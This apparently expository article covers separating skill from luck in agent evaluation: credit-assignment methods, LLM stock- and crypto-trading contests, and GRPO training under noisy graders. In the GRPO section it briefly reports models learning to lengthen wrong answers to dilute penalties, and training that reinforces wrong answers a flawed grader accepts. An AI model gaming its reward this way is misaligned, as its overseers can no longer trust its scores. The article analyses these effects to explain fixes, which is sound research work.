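A luck-adjusted total doesn't show which decisions helped. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the return of a single run among the agent's choices and the environment's chance events. They treat the environment as an imaginary second player that moves after the agent, with fixed odds for each move. Every move, by either player, changes the return the agent can expect, and the formula adds up these changes:

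*G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]*

Here G is the return and V(s₀) is the expected return from the starting state. A is the change in expected return caused by the agent's action a in state s, and B is the change caused by the environment's transition to the next state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards and is 1 in the example below.

Suppose a dispatcher makes two decisions in a day, each between two options that its policy picks with equal probability. In the morning it can send its vans along the coast, where it can expect to deliver 90 parcels, or inland, where it can expect 80, so the starting value is 85. A storm is as likely as clear weather and would reduce the expected total on the coast to 60. Later the dispatcher can reroute the vans or leave them where they are, and a closed bridge may reopen.

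| Event | Expected total before | Expected total after | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher chooses the coast | 85 | 90 | +5 | Action |
| Storm arrives | 90 | 60 | −30 | Environment |
| Dispatcher reroutes the vans | 60 | 68 | +8 | Action |
| Bridge reopens | 68 | 74 | +6 | Environment |

The day ends with 74 parcels, 11 below the starting value. The dispatcher's choices added 13, and chance reduced the total by 24. Adding back the 24 lost to chance gives a luck-adjusted score of 98. Poker's correction for a dealt card works the same way.

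The action terms compare each choice with what the same agent would usually do, so they average zero over its own choices. An excellent dispatcher that always reroutes in a storm gets no credit for rerouting, because its expected total already includes the benefit. Its skill is reflected in the starting value. To compare two agents, an evaluator can score the second agent's choices using the first agent's expected totals. The action terms then add up, on average, to the difference in skill between the two agents.

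All of this depends on knowing the odds of the environment's moves, which an evaluator usually has to learn from data. Pan and Schölkopf train a neural network that sorts the environment's responses into a limited set of moves and estimates the odds of each.

A mistake in these odds moves credit between skill and luck without changing the total. If the model assigns storms a probability of 25% instead of the true 50%, the coast appears to be worth 105 parcels, the starting value becomes 92.5, and the choice of the coast earns +12.5 instead of +5. The storm's term changes from −30 to −45, and the terms still add up to 74.

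### Hindsight must not reveal the action

When nobody has specified which outside events a baseline should include, the agent can be trained to find useful hindsight information itself, as in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly with children she has just met but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. An ordinary baseline is based on an average teammate, so the win reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's strength, the predicted result is already close to a win, and Alice gets little credit for it.

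The baseline can safely include Megan's strength because Alice's play didn't cause it. The dispatcher's morning decision shows what happens when a baseline includes information that reveals the action. Suppose the inland route is worth 80 parcels in any weather, while the coastal route is worth 60 in a storm and 120 on a clear day. The four cases in the table are equally likely, and the last three columns give the dispatcher's expected parcels minus three different baselines.

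| Case | Expected parcels | Ordinary baseline | Baseline knows the weather | Baseline knows the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, storm | 60 | −25 | −10 | −30 |
| Coast, clear | 120 | +35 | +20 | +30 |
| Inland, storm | 80 | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| Inland, clear | 80 | −5 | −20 | 0 |

The coast averages +5 and the inland route −5 with the ordinary baseline. If the baseline depends on the weather, both averages stay the same, but the signal is less noisy and its mean square falls from 475 to 250. If the baseline depends on the route, both averages are zero because it compares each route only with itself, so the dispatcher never learns that the coast is better.

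Some leaks are less obvious, such as salt on the vans at the end of the day, which would also reveal the route. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if hindsight information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew at the time, using it keeps learning unbiased and never makes the comparison noisier. They also derive a correction for information that reveals something about the action, but the correction can add noise, and it fails if the information rules out any action the agent might have taken.

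### A test with a skill branch and a luck branch

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) goes further and simulates what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The method takes a finished run, replaces some of the agent's actions with fresh draws from a baseline policy, and compares the two returns. Each action's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a player adds to every group it could join. Here the players are the agent's actions.

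One test of the method used a task with 100 steps and two possible actions at each step. The first action sends the agent down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, regardless of what the agent does afterwards. The best policy chooses the skill branch and then the correct final action, which earns about twice as much on average as the luck branch.

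Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested their method, two standard algorithms (PPO and REINFORCE) and eight earlier credit-assignment methods, using 50 random seeds for each condition. A run succeeded if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time, at every step where its action mattered, for 200 episodes in a row. Each run was limited to 3,000 episodes.

Without added noise, several other methods did as well as the new one or better. When the rewards carried random noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the size of the prize, the new method outperformed all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim explain that the real and simulated runs share some of their noise, which cancels when the method compares them. Each episode takes twice as many simulated steps, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On another task, where it used 16 simulated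 runs per episode, it still needed the fewest episodes but not the fewest steps.

This is good evidence that counterfactual credit can help when rewards are late and noisy and few actions matter. But the task is tiny, and its designers built it to have these features. They expect little benefit where rewards are frequent or immediate, or where the environment has no randomness.

The method also needs a causal model, which specifies what stays the same when an action changes. Li, Lee and Bareinboim reuse the recorded outcome while the simulated run matches the real one, and draw new random noise once the two differ. They show that this choice doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how a single day's decision is judged. If a dispatcher chose the coastal route and met a storm, the simulated inland route might get clear weather, unless the storm was already part of the state when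 the dispatcher chose. A replay with a fixed noise schedule would keep the storm in both runs.

The method can save time by using a value model to estimate how a simulated run would end, but any error in that model biases the credit. Simulating every run to the end avoids this bias but adds noise.

Credit also depends on the baseline policy. In a small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step earned similar credit when the baseline moved at random, but when the baseline headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door earned almost nothing because the baseline would have taken them too.

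## What do trading contests between language models show about luck and skill?

In trading contests, language models differ consistently in how they trade, but the contests are too short and noisy to show which models trade well. Researchers who separated the effects of the agents' choices from those of market movements found hardly any sign of skill at picking stocks. Trading is a hard case for schemes that reward agents for beating their peers, because market movements are large and affect some agents much more than others.

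### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 launched in October 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies. Every two to three minutes, each model got fresh prices, some technical indicators and the state of its own account, but no news. It could then buy, sell short (bet that a price will fall), hold or close a position. All six models had the same instructions to maximise their own profit, so their goal didn't depend on how the others did, although a public leaderboard ranked the results.

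The models could also use leverage, which means holding positions worth more than the account. In Nof1's worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with 20-fold leverage. About 16 hours later, bitcoin was up 2.6%, and the account's total return had risen from 2.6% to 23.0%. By then the account was worth $12,296 and held three open positions worth about $91,000 in total, so a 1% fall in all three coins would have wiped out more than 7% of the account's value.

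Claude finished the season on 3 November with $5,799, according to results that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported. Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, followed by DeepSeek with $10,489. Gemini 2.5 Pro had $5,445 left, Grok 4 had $4,208 and GPT-5 had $4,126. Together the six accounts lost about 30%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5 instead of the 59% that Azhang's figure implies, but GPT-5 is last either way.

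Azhang wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end", so an earlier closing date might well have produced a different winner. Nof1 warned during the season that early successes might be luck and that rankings had changed from one trial run to the next. The models' trading habits were steadier than their rankings. Claude hardly ever sold short, and Qwen consistently took the largest positions. Observers can therefore learn an agent's trading style from a few short runs, long before they can judge its skill.

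### Season 1.5 and the effect of seeing one's rank

Season 1.5 followed in November and December 2025. Eight models traded US stocks for two weeks, and each had a separate $10,000 account in each of four modes, which ForkLog lists:

- New Baseline gave the models news, market data and a memory.
- Monk Mode told them to concentrate on preserving their capital.
- Situational Awareness let them see their rivals' results and their own rank.
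- Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade.

According to Business Standard, only 6 of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the mode that showed rank. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

One Aigazine report puts Grok 4.20's winning balance at $11,139, and another puts it at $16,171. The first figure may combine the model's four accounts while the second covers only the best one. The accounts also kept trading after the contest closed on 3 December, which may account for some of the difference. Neither figure is official, so the count of profitable accounts, 6 of 32, is a safer guide to the results.

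The results can't show whether Grok won because it could see its rank, since each model traded only once in each mode. The gap between a model's accounts in Situational Awareness and New Baseline reflects both the effect of the mode and the luck in each account, and one run per mode gives no way to measure that luck.

Averaging the gap over all eight models would cancel some of the luck specific to each model, but not the luck they shared by trading in the same two weeks. If seeing the standings made the models buy more stock, the average would show a benefit if the market rose during those weeks and a loss if it fell.

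Besides showing the standings, the mode also changed the models' goal. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper on the contest, describes the mode's goal as becoming number 1 instead of achieving long-term growth. That goal alone may encourage gambling. A proper test would keep the goal fixed, show the standings to half of each model's accounts, and repeat this over many periods.

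Other contests look similar. The blog Flat Circle, whose count Business Standard quotes, tracked 11 market arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two. With several models in each arena, some would make money by luck even if none had any skill.

### Exposure and alpha

Comparing traders with one another removes the market's effect only if they all hold the same amount of it, and they rarely do. Financial analysts therefore split a return into the part that comes from exposure and the part left over:

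*return above cash = alpha + beta × market return above cash + style terms + noise*

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. An agent with half its money in a market fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5. The style terms measure how strongly the portfolio moves with groups of stocks that tend to rise and fall together, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha, the usual measure of skill at picking stocks, is the average return that none of these exposures explains.

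Suppose two agents have betas of 0.35 and 0.70 and no alpha. If the market falls by 18.6%, the first agent beats the second by about 6.5 percentage points. If the market rises by 12.1%, the first agent trails by about 4.2 points. A relative reward would therefore favour the cautious agent when the market falls and the bold one when it rises, though neither has any skill at picking stocks. Estimating each agent's beta is like measuring each delivery agent's sensitivity to the storm.

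An agent might adjust its exposure skilfully, holding more stock before a rise and less before a fall. Evaluators have to check this timing separately, because a regression with a fixed beta describes only the average exposure.

### A market that can be replayed

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned +12.1% in the rising market of January to November 2026, −18.6% in the slow fall of 2022, and +17.2% in the crash and recovery of 2020. Each agent starts with $100,000, can hold up to 10 of 56 large stocks, and can't borrow or sell short. It makes decisions after every fifth trading day, and its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

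Replaying history makes repeated runs possible, but it can also let agents see information from after their decisions. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an agent that decides at the 4 p.m. close can read news from that evening. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were priced from close to close. It lost 0.07% when each headline appeared at its publication time and trades began at the next open. The benchmark therefore shows an agent only the headlines published before its decision.

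Models may also remember the period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance). Agents therefore play each period both with real names and "blind", with names, dates and price levels disguised to limit the use of such memories. The memories seemed to help their trading little. Real names didn't improve Luna's forecasts, and across the models they mostly led agents to hold more stock.

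A final check tests whether the software leaks future information to the agent. It replays the agent's recorded replies in a market whose prices and headlines are random after a chosen day. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay the same. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check, and it caught all of them when the chosen days were days when the agent traded. When the chosen days were at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

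### What 91 runs found

Wang did 91 runs with six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. For each run, Wang regressed the daily return above Treasury bills on four factors: the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers).

No run had a statistically significant alpha. The largest t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.79 in absolute value, and significance normally requires about 2. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, with each component counted by its absolute size. For example, if exposure added 7 points and alpha subtracted 2, exposure's share would be 7/9, or 78%, although the net return was 5 points.

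A single run is a weak test, so 91 insignificant results don't prove that every agent lacked skill. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so any positive average edge among these agents in these markets was probably tiny.

The agents' timing was no better. In 2022 all six models on average lost less than SPY, but only because they held a lot of cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule returned more than every agent in that period.

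### Comparing each choice with a random one

Wang also tested the agents' 9,101 individual buys and sells. The test kept the day and direction of each trade but replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector. Repeating this 1,000 times showed how an agent with the same habits but no ability to choose among similar stocks would have performed. These simulated agents are in effect a peer group with known, fixed skill, and they face the same days and sector swings as the real agent.

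An agent with no skill at selection would average the 50th percentile of the random choices. The real runs averaged the 54th. If the runs were independent, luck alone would typically move that average by about 3 points, so it could plausibly explain the difference. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, compared with the between four and five expected by chance in each group. When the program replaced whole portfolios in the same way, the agents averaged the 48th percentile.

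The random choices also guard against mistaking a lead over SPY for skill. The agents chose from a list of today's largest companies, so nearly any selection from it would have done well in the past. Twenty trading days after a purchase, the stocks the agents had bought were ahead of SPY by an average of 1.01%, with a t-statistic of 2.8, but the stocks they had sold were also ahead, by 0.94%.

All five models that traded actively tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, but a stock's news score had almost no correlation with its return the following week. In a separate test with Luna and Gemini, removing the headlines changed the total return by only −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

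### How many runs, and how many years?

Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, or 5.7 without Llama, by far the smallest model. Luna's six blind runs for 2026 ended between +1.5% and +16.1%. Compared with the other models' averages, its best run would have ranked first of six and its worst fifth.

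Averaging over more runs can reduce the effect of this kind of luck. If the differences between seeds follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 for a single run. Two models whose true averages differ by 2 points would need about 42 runs each for the expected gap to reach two standard errors.

Even a perfect estimate of the average return in 2026 would describe only one year, and detecting a lasting edge takes much longer. With about a year of daily returns, the standard error of a run's alpha was typically 7.2% a year. It shrinks with the square root of the number of years T, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year can expect to reach a t-statistic of 2 when

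*5 / (7.2/√T) = 2, which gives T = (2 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 8.3 years*

Even then, bad luck would keep the agent below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of passing would take nearly 17 years. In a two-week contest, the standard error would be about 37% a year even if the accounts were no more volatile than Wang's, and Alpha Arena's leveraged accounts were certainly more volatile.

Running the same agent many times in parallel doesn't replace those years. If the runs tend to hold the same stocks, their results depend on the same luck. Developers also replace their models every few months, so no model is likely to stay current long enough to build an eight-year record. Random-choice tests help by removing some of the noise from each decision, but they too can only use the markets that have occurred.

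A developer can change an agent's exposure to the market far more easily than its skill. Wang added one instruction to Luna's prompt, to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of Luna's money in stocks fell in all six matched pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. In the same experiment, a fixed cash minimum of 30% raised the return by 11.9 percentage points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 in 2020. None of the rules improved Luna's choice of stocks. A developer who adjusted the prompt to win a ranking in a falling market could therefore make the agent worse in a rising one.

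### Larger models and Chinese stocks

Most of Wang's models were small or mid-size. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger ones on stocks in the CSI300, an index of big Chinese companies, between January 2024 and April 2026. The agents could use six research tools but saw only prices and figures calculated from them. The benchmark, KTD-Fin, hides company names and dates in both the prompts and the tools' replies, so that models can't rely on what they remember about a company.

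The disguise worked well. When ten models tried to identify the stock and the date from the disguised data, the best one got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time. In a version where the agent saw only the stocks' identifiers, Step-3.5-Flash traded and lost a little money when the tickers were real, but kept everything in cash when they were disguised.

Zhu and colleagues divide each agent's return into a common part for the market, a part for nine styles, and selection alpha. The table gives the results, in percent over the whole period, for the six models with the highest selection alpha. The index returned 36.9%.

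| Model | Headline return (median run) | Return in the breakdown (average over runs) | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +70.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +36.9 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +53.3 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +51.8 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +48.6 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +33.3 | −13.7 |

Ranking the models by selection alpha instead of headline return moves Claude Opus 4.7 from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from second to sixth. Zhu and colleagues seem to overstate the change when they describe the two rankings as sharply different. The same four models are at the bottom of both, in the same order, and only 6 of the 45 pairs of models change places. Separating skill from exposure also doesn't explain most of GPT-5.5's fall, since it is already fifth by average return. Only 3 pairs change places between the average-return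 and selection-alpha rankings.

The size of the returns is more informative than their ranking. All ten models gained from the market and from their styles, but nine lost money on their choice of individual stocks. GPT-5.5 beat the index by 24 points in its median run, yet its average selection alpha was −14.9%. Claude's average of +0.2% is effectively zero, and its lead of 0.9 points over Qwen is too small to count as evidence of greater skill. The four models with the worst selection also traded the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 for the other six.

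### When the simulator reorders the agents

A score can also depend on how a simulator carries out orders. The simplest assumption is that every order is filled completely at the price the agent has just seen, but real orders take time, cost money and may be filled only in part. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested whether the assumptions about execution change the agents' ranking as well as their returns.

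Xue had five language-model agents and seven simple trading rules trade two artificial assets. All twelve traded on the same ten price paths in each type of market and made 12 decisions on each path. Xue then changed only how orders were executed, from near-ideal execution to a default setting that delays each order by one step and adds trading costs. Xue ranked the twelve by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability.

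In a calm market, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.82. This measure is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In a volatile market it fell to 0.21, meaning about 26 of the 66 pairs were in the opposite order. Simple rules took the top five places under near-ideal execution, and language models took four of the top five under the default setting.

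This is because a one-step delay changes which price movements an agent benefits from. With only 12 returns per run, changing one or two can greatly alter the estimated variability. When Xue ranked the agents by total return instead, the correlation in the volatile market was 0.70.

Giving every agent the same price path doesn't solve this problem, because the agents trade at different rates and the same delay affects them differently. The designer chose the execution setting, so its effect isn't luck in the usual sense. Xue recommends rerunning the whole ranking under at least one other plausible setting. Subtracting estimated costs from each score afterwards isn't enough, because an agent's own costs explained almost none of its change in rank.

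The correlation of 0.21 is an extreme result from a very small test. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52 and slightly overlaps the calm market's interval of 0.48 to 0.94. With ten assets and 11 of the agents, the correlation in the volatile market was 0.85. For the seven simple rules on real prices, it stayed between 0.71 and 0.90. Execution is therefore most likely to determine the ranking when a contest is short and the leaders are nearly tied, as they often are in public arenas.

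### How far the evidence reaches

All three benchmark studies are preprints. Wang's agents used one general prompt, with no tools or long-term memory, and each Claude model had only one seed per period. The main runs were also long-only, so an agent that could recognise bad stocks could not profit by betting against them. Wang allowed short selling in a smaller study of 54 runs with nine stocks and index funds. Short selling helped in 2022 but hurt in 2020, and alpha stayed negative in all but one setting.

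Zhu and colleagues' results make model size a less likely explanation for the missing alpha, since their ten models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. But they tested a single market and gave the agents no news or company accounts. Large, heavily traded stocks are also among the hardest places to find an edge. Wang found that an hour after a headline appeared, its remaining effect on the price was too small to measure. Smaller companies, private data, faster trading or newer models could give different results.

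Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Business Standard that the same agents should do better inside a high-end hedge fund, with its research and better execution. Business Standard also quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who argues that people will keep quiet about AI trading strategies once they start to work. If he is right, public contests will under-represent the most skilled agents, because their owners can gain more by trading than by placing on a leaderboard.

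## What happens when agents are trained on rewards relative to a group?

Agents trained on rewards relative to a group learn from the differences between several attempts at the same task. This works well when better choices cause those differences, but the training algorithm reinforces a lucky or misgraded attempt in the same way as a good one. The best-known method, GRPO, can also turn small differences into large ones. Researchers have tried to reduce these problems by exposing every attempt in a group to the same random events, and by replacing a judge's scores with a tournament among the attempts.

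### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and it trains a language model without a separate value model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task G times, producing a group of G rollouts.
2. A grader scores each rollout, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
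3. The algorithm divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A limit called clipping restrains how far one batch of rollouts can push these probabilities.

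With eight rollouts in a group, the advantages are:

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.46 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.53 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is almost the same as in RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other rollouts' scores. GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own score, so the difference is (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, or 7/8 in a group of eight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through the algebra. The main difference between the two methods is the division in GRPO's third step.

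### What the division does

If GRPO only subtracted the mean, a single success in a group of eight would have an advantage of 0.875, and each success in an evenly split group would have 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap, raising these values to 2.47 and 0.94. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails have a small standard deviation and so get extra weight.

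*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups. If the model solves a task with probability p, GRPO weights an improvement in p by

*1/√(p(1 − p))*

This weight is 2 when p is 50%, about 3.3 when p is 10%, and about 10 when p is 1%. A small improvement on a task the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts five times as much as the same improvement on a task it solves half the time. Without the division, every improvement has the same weight.

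This is a bias only if the goal is to raise the average success rate, and a developer might well want to give hard tasks more weight. But the formula gives just as much extra weight to tasks the model solves 99% of the time, where many of the apparent failures may be grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct rollouts, about two thirds of the apparent failures on such a task are actually correct.

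Liu and colleagues found a second bias in GRPO, which comes from dividing each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer but only 0.001 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

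Liu and colleagues' fix, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because it removes both divisions at once, this test is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone.

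Dropping that division doesn't remove every distortion, either. Only groups with mixed results produce any learning signal, and those groups are unrepresentative. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a mixed group of eight still has at least one success, so its mean is at least 12.5% and the success looks less exceptional than it was. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, within the mixed groups, correct answers get too little credit on hard tasks and too much on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the error. In this example the right normalised advantage would be √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4, but a group of eight can't give more than 2.47. (If the average also includes the groups that produce no signal, the update without the division does point in the right direction.)

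### False differences from a faulty grader

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, but the grader wrongly fails each correct rollout with probability q, independently of the others. The group should produce no learning signal. It will show a false difference unless the grader passes all the rollouts or fails all of them, so the probability of a false difference is

*1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G*

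This probability is 0.57 for q = 0.10 and G = 8, and it is still 0.15 when q is only 0.02. Larger groups make the problem more common. With 16 rollouts and q = 0.10, the probability is 0.81.

If the grader wrongly fails one of the eight, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35, so the algorithm discourages a good solution. Without the division, the values would be −0.875 and +0.125, so the division makes this noise nearly three times as large. All eight rollouts are equally likely to be misgraded, so without the division these errors average out over many groups, though they still make each update less reliable.

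Graders can also pass wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the two kinds of error together shrink the average Dr. GRPO update by a factor of

*1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate*

With both rates at 10%, the model learns from a signal 80% as strong as it should be.

A developer who knows the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b can correct for them. A rollout with a true reward of r gets an average grade of a + (1 − a − b)r, so subtracting a from the grade and dividing by 1 − a − b gives a reward that equals r on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an unbiased correction of this kind, and another that needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise.

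However, correcting the rewards in this way has no effect on standard GRPO, because subtracting the group mean already removes a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − a − b. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore also adjusts for the effect of noise on the standard deviation, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Neither correction can identify which rollout in a particular group the grader got wrong, so the false differences remain.

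These methods treat grading errors as random. A grader that consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer causes a more serious problem, because rollouts with that answer will repeatedly score higher than rollouts the grader correctly rejects in their groups, and more data only reinforces the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

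### Giving the whole group the same luck

Faulty tools also create false differences between rollouts. If a customer database goes down during one rollout but not during the other seven, the algorithm will discourage whatever the agent did in that rollout. Sakib tested whether paired rollouts, which share one noise schedule, help an agent learn when tools are faulty.

The agent was Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, working in the simulated back office described earlier. Sakib tied each random draw to an event, so two rollouts with the same schedule met the same fault at the same event. The consequences could still differ depending on how the agent responded. For example, an agent that waited after a "too many requests" error could carry on, while one that kept calling the tool would keep failing.

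Sakib trained the agent under two kinds of noise. In one set of runs, the tools had random faults. In the other, the tools worked but the grader failed 10% of correct rollouts. For each kind of noise, three runs used paired rollouts and three used independent schedules, with matching random seeds. Each run used standard GRPO advantages and lasted 100 steps, with 24 groups of eight rollouts per step. Two more runs had no noise.

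Sakib registered the criteria for success on 8 September 2026, before 13 of these 14 runs, and disclosed that the other, a pilot, was already complete. The table shows paired rollouts' lead over independent rollouts in percentage points of true success, ignoring grading errors.

| Test | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning under tool faults | Average lead of at least 3 points over the learning curve, and a lead in every seed | Missed: +3.7 on average, but −0.2 in one seed |
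| Learning under grading errors | Same | Missed: +0.3 on average |
| Recovery when the first attempt at every change to a record fails | Average lead of at least 5 points in the later part of training, and a lead in every seed | Met: +5.4 on average |
| Fault types absent from training | 90% interval excludes a loss of more than 3 points | Met: +2.3, with an interval from −0.4 to +5.2 |

The most favourable result came at the end of training under tool faults. Agents trained with paired rollouts succeeded on 66.8% of test tasks, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with independent schedules, a difference of 5.1 points before rounding. Agents trained without noise succeeded on 56.4%, so pairing seems to have added about as much as training with faults did.

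That gain is uncertain, though. It was 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three seeds, so one seed accounts for two thirds of it. The 95% interval for the learning-curve lead runs from −0.4 to +7.8 points, and the interval for the recovery test also includes zero. When Sakib repeated one of the grading-error runs with the same settings and seed on a different type of processor, its learning-curve average rose from 85.2% to 90.2%. If changing the hardware can move a run's result by 5 points, three seeds are too few to detect a 3-point effect reliably.

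Pairing prevented false differences. When grading errors were independent, 55.8% of the all-correct groups showed a false difference, close to the 57% that the formula predicts. None of these groups showed one when the errors were shared, because the grader either passed or failed the whole group.

### Why less noisy comparisons can produce noisier updates

Sakib also measured the variance of the gradient, the estimate the algorithm uses to update each weight. The variance was lower with paired rollouts at all eight tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model), by 21% to 30% under grading errors and by 40% to 63% under tool faults. But Sakib also gives an example in which pairing makes the differences between rewards less noisy and the gradient much noisier.

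In the example, an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and only one of them earns a reward. Each group has eight rollouts, and the grader marks 10% of successes as failures. When the rollouts in a group share the grader's errors, the variance of the difference between two rewards falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient rises from 0.0026 to 0.0058, a factor of 2.2.

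A smaller case shows how this can happen. Suppose a group has two successful rollouts, each of which pushes one weight up by 1, and the grader cancels each success with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, each error removes only one push, which has a variance of 0.09, so the total has a variance of 0.18. If the errors are shared, an error removes both pushes, so the total is either 2 or 0 and its variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36.

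Now suppose one success pushes the weight up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1. Independent errors still give a variance of 0.18, because an error can cancel one push and leave the other unopposed. With shared errors, the two pushes always offset each other, so the variance is zero.

Sakib proves the general rule for a grader that sometimes fails correct rollouts but never passes wrong ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, sharing the errors lowers the variance of the gradient if and only if, on average,

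*squared length of the combined push < sum of the squared lengths of the separate pushes*

Here a push is the change to the weights that one successful rollout would make, relative to the average over the whole group. In the two-action example, all the successes push a single weight in the same direction, so the combined push is large, the left side of the condition exceeds the right, and sharing does harm. The language-model agent had 33.6 million trainable weights, and its successful rollouts pushed them in many different directions. The left side was only 19% to 27% of the right, and pairing reduced the variance.

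The measurements are limited because all eight checkpoints came from two training runs, and Sakib gives no uncertainty intervals for the reductions. The main measure also left out the division by the standard deviation, which was used in training. Pairing did better in 15 of 16 cases on a second measure that included this division and the trainer's other weights.

A less noisy gradient doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Six of the eight checkpoints came from the seed in which pairing fell slightly behind on the learning curve. One of the six was the untrained model, which both runs shared. Pairing may have changed something else that matters, such as the size of the average update, or its benefit may have been too small to see in that run.

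### What shared schedules cost

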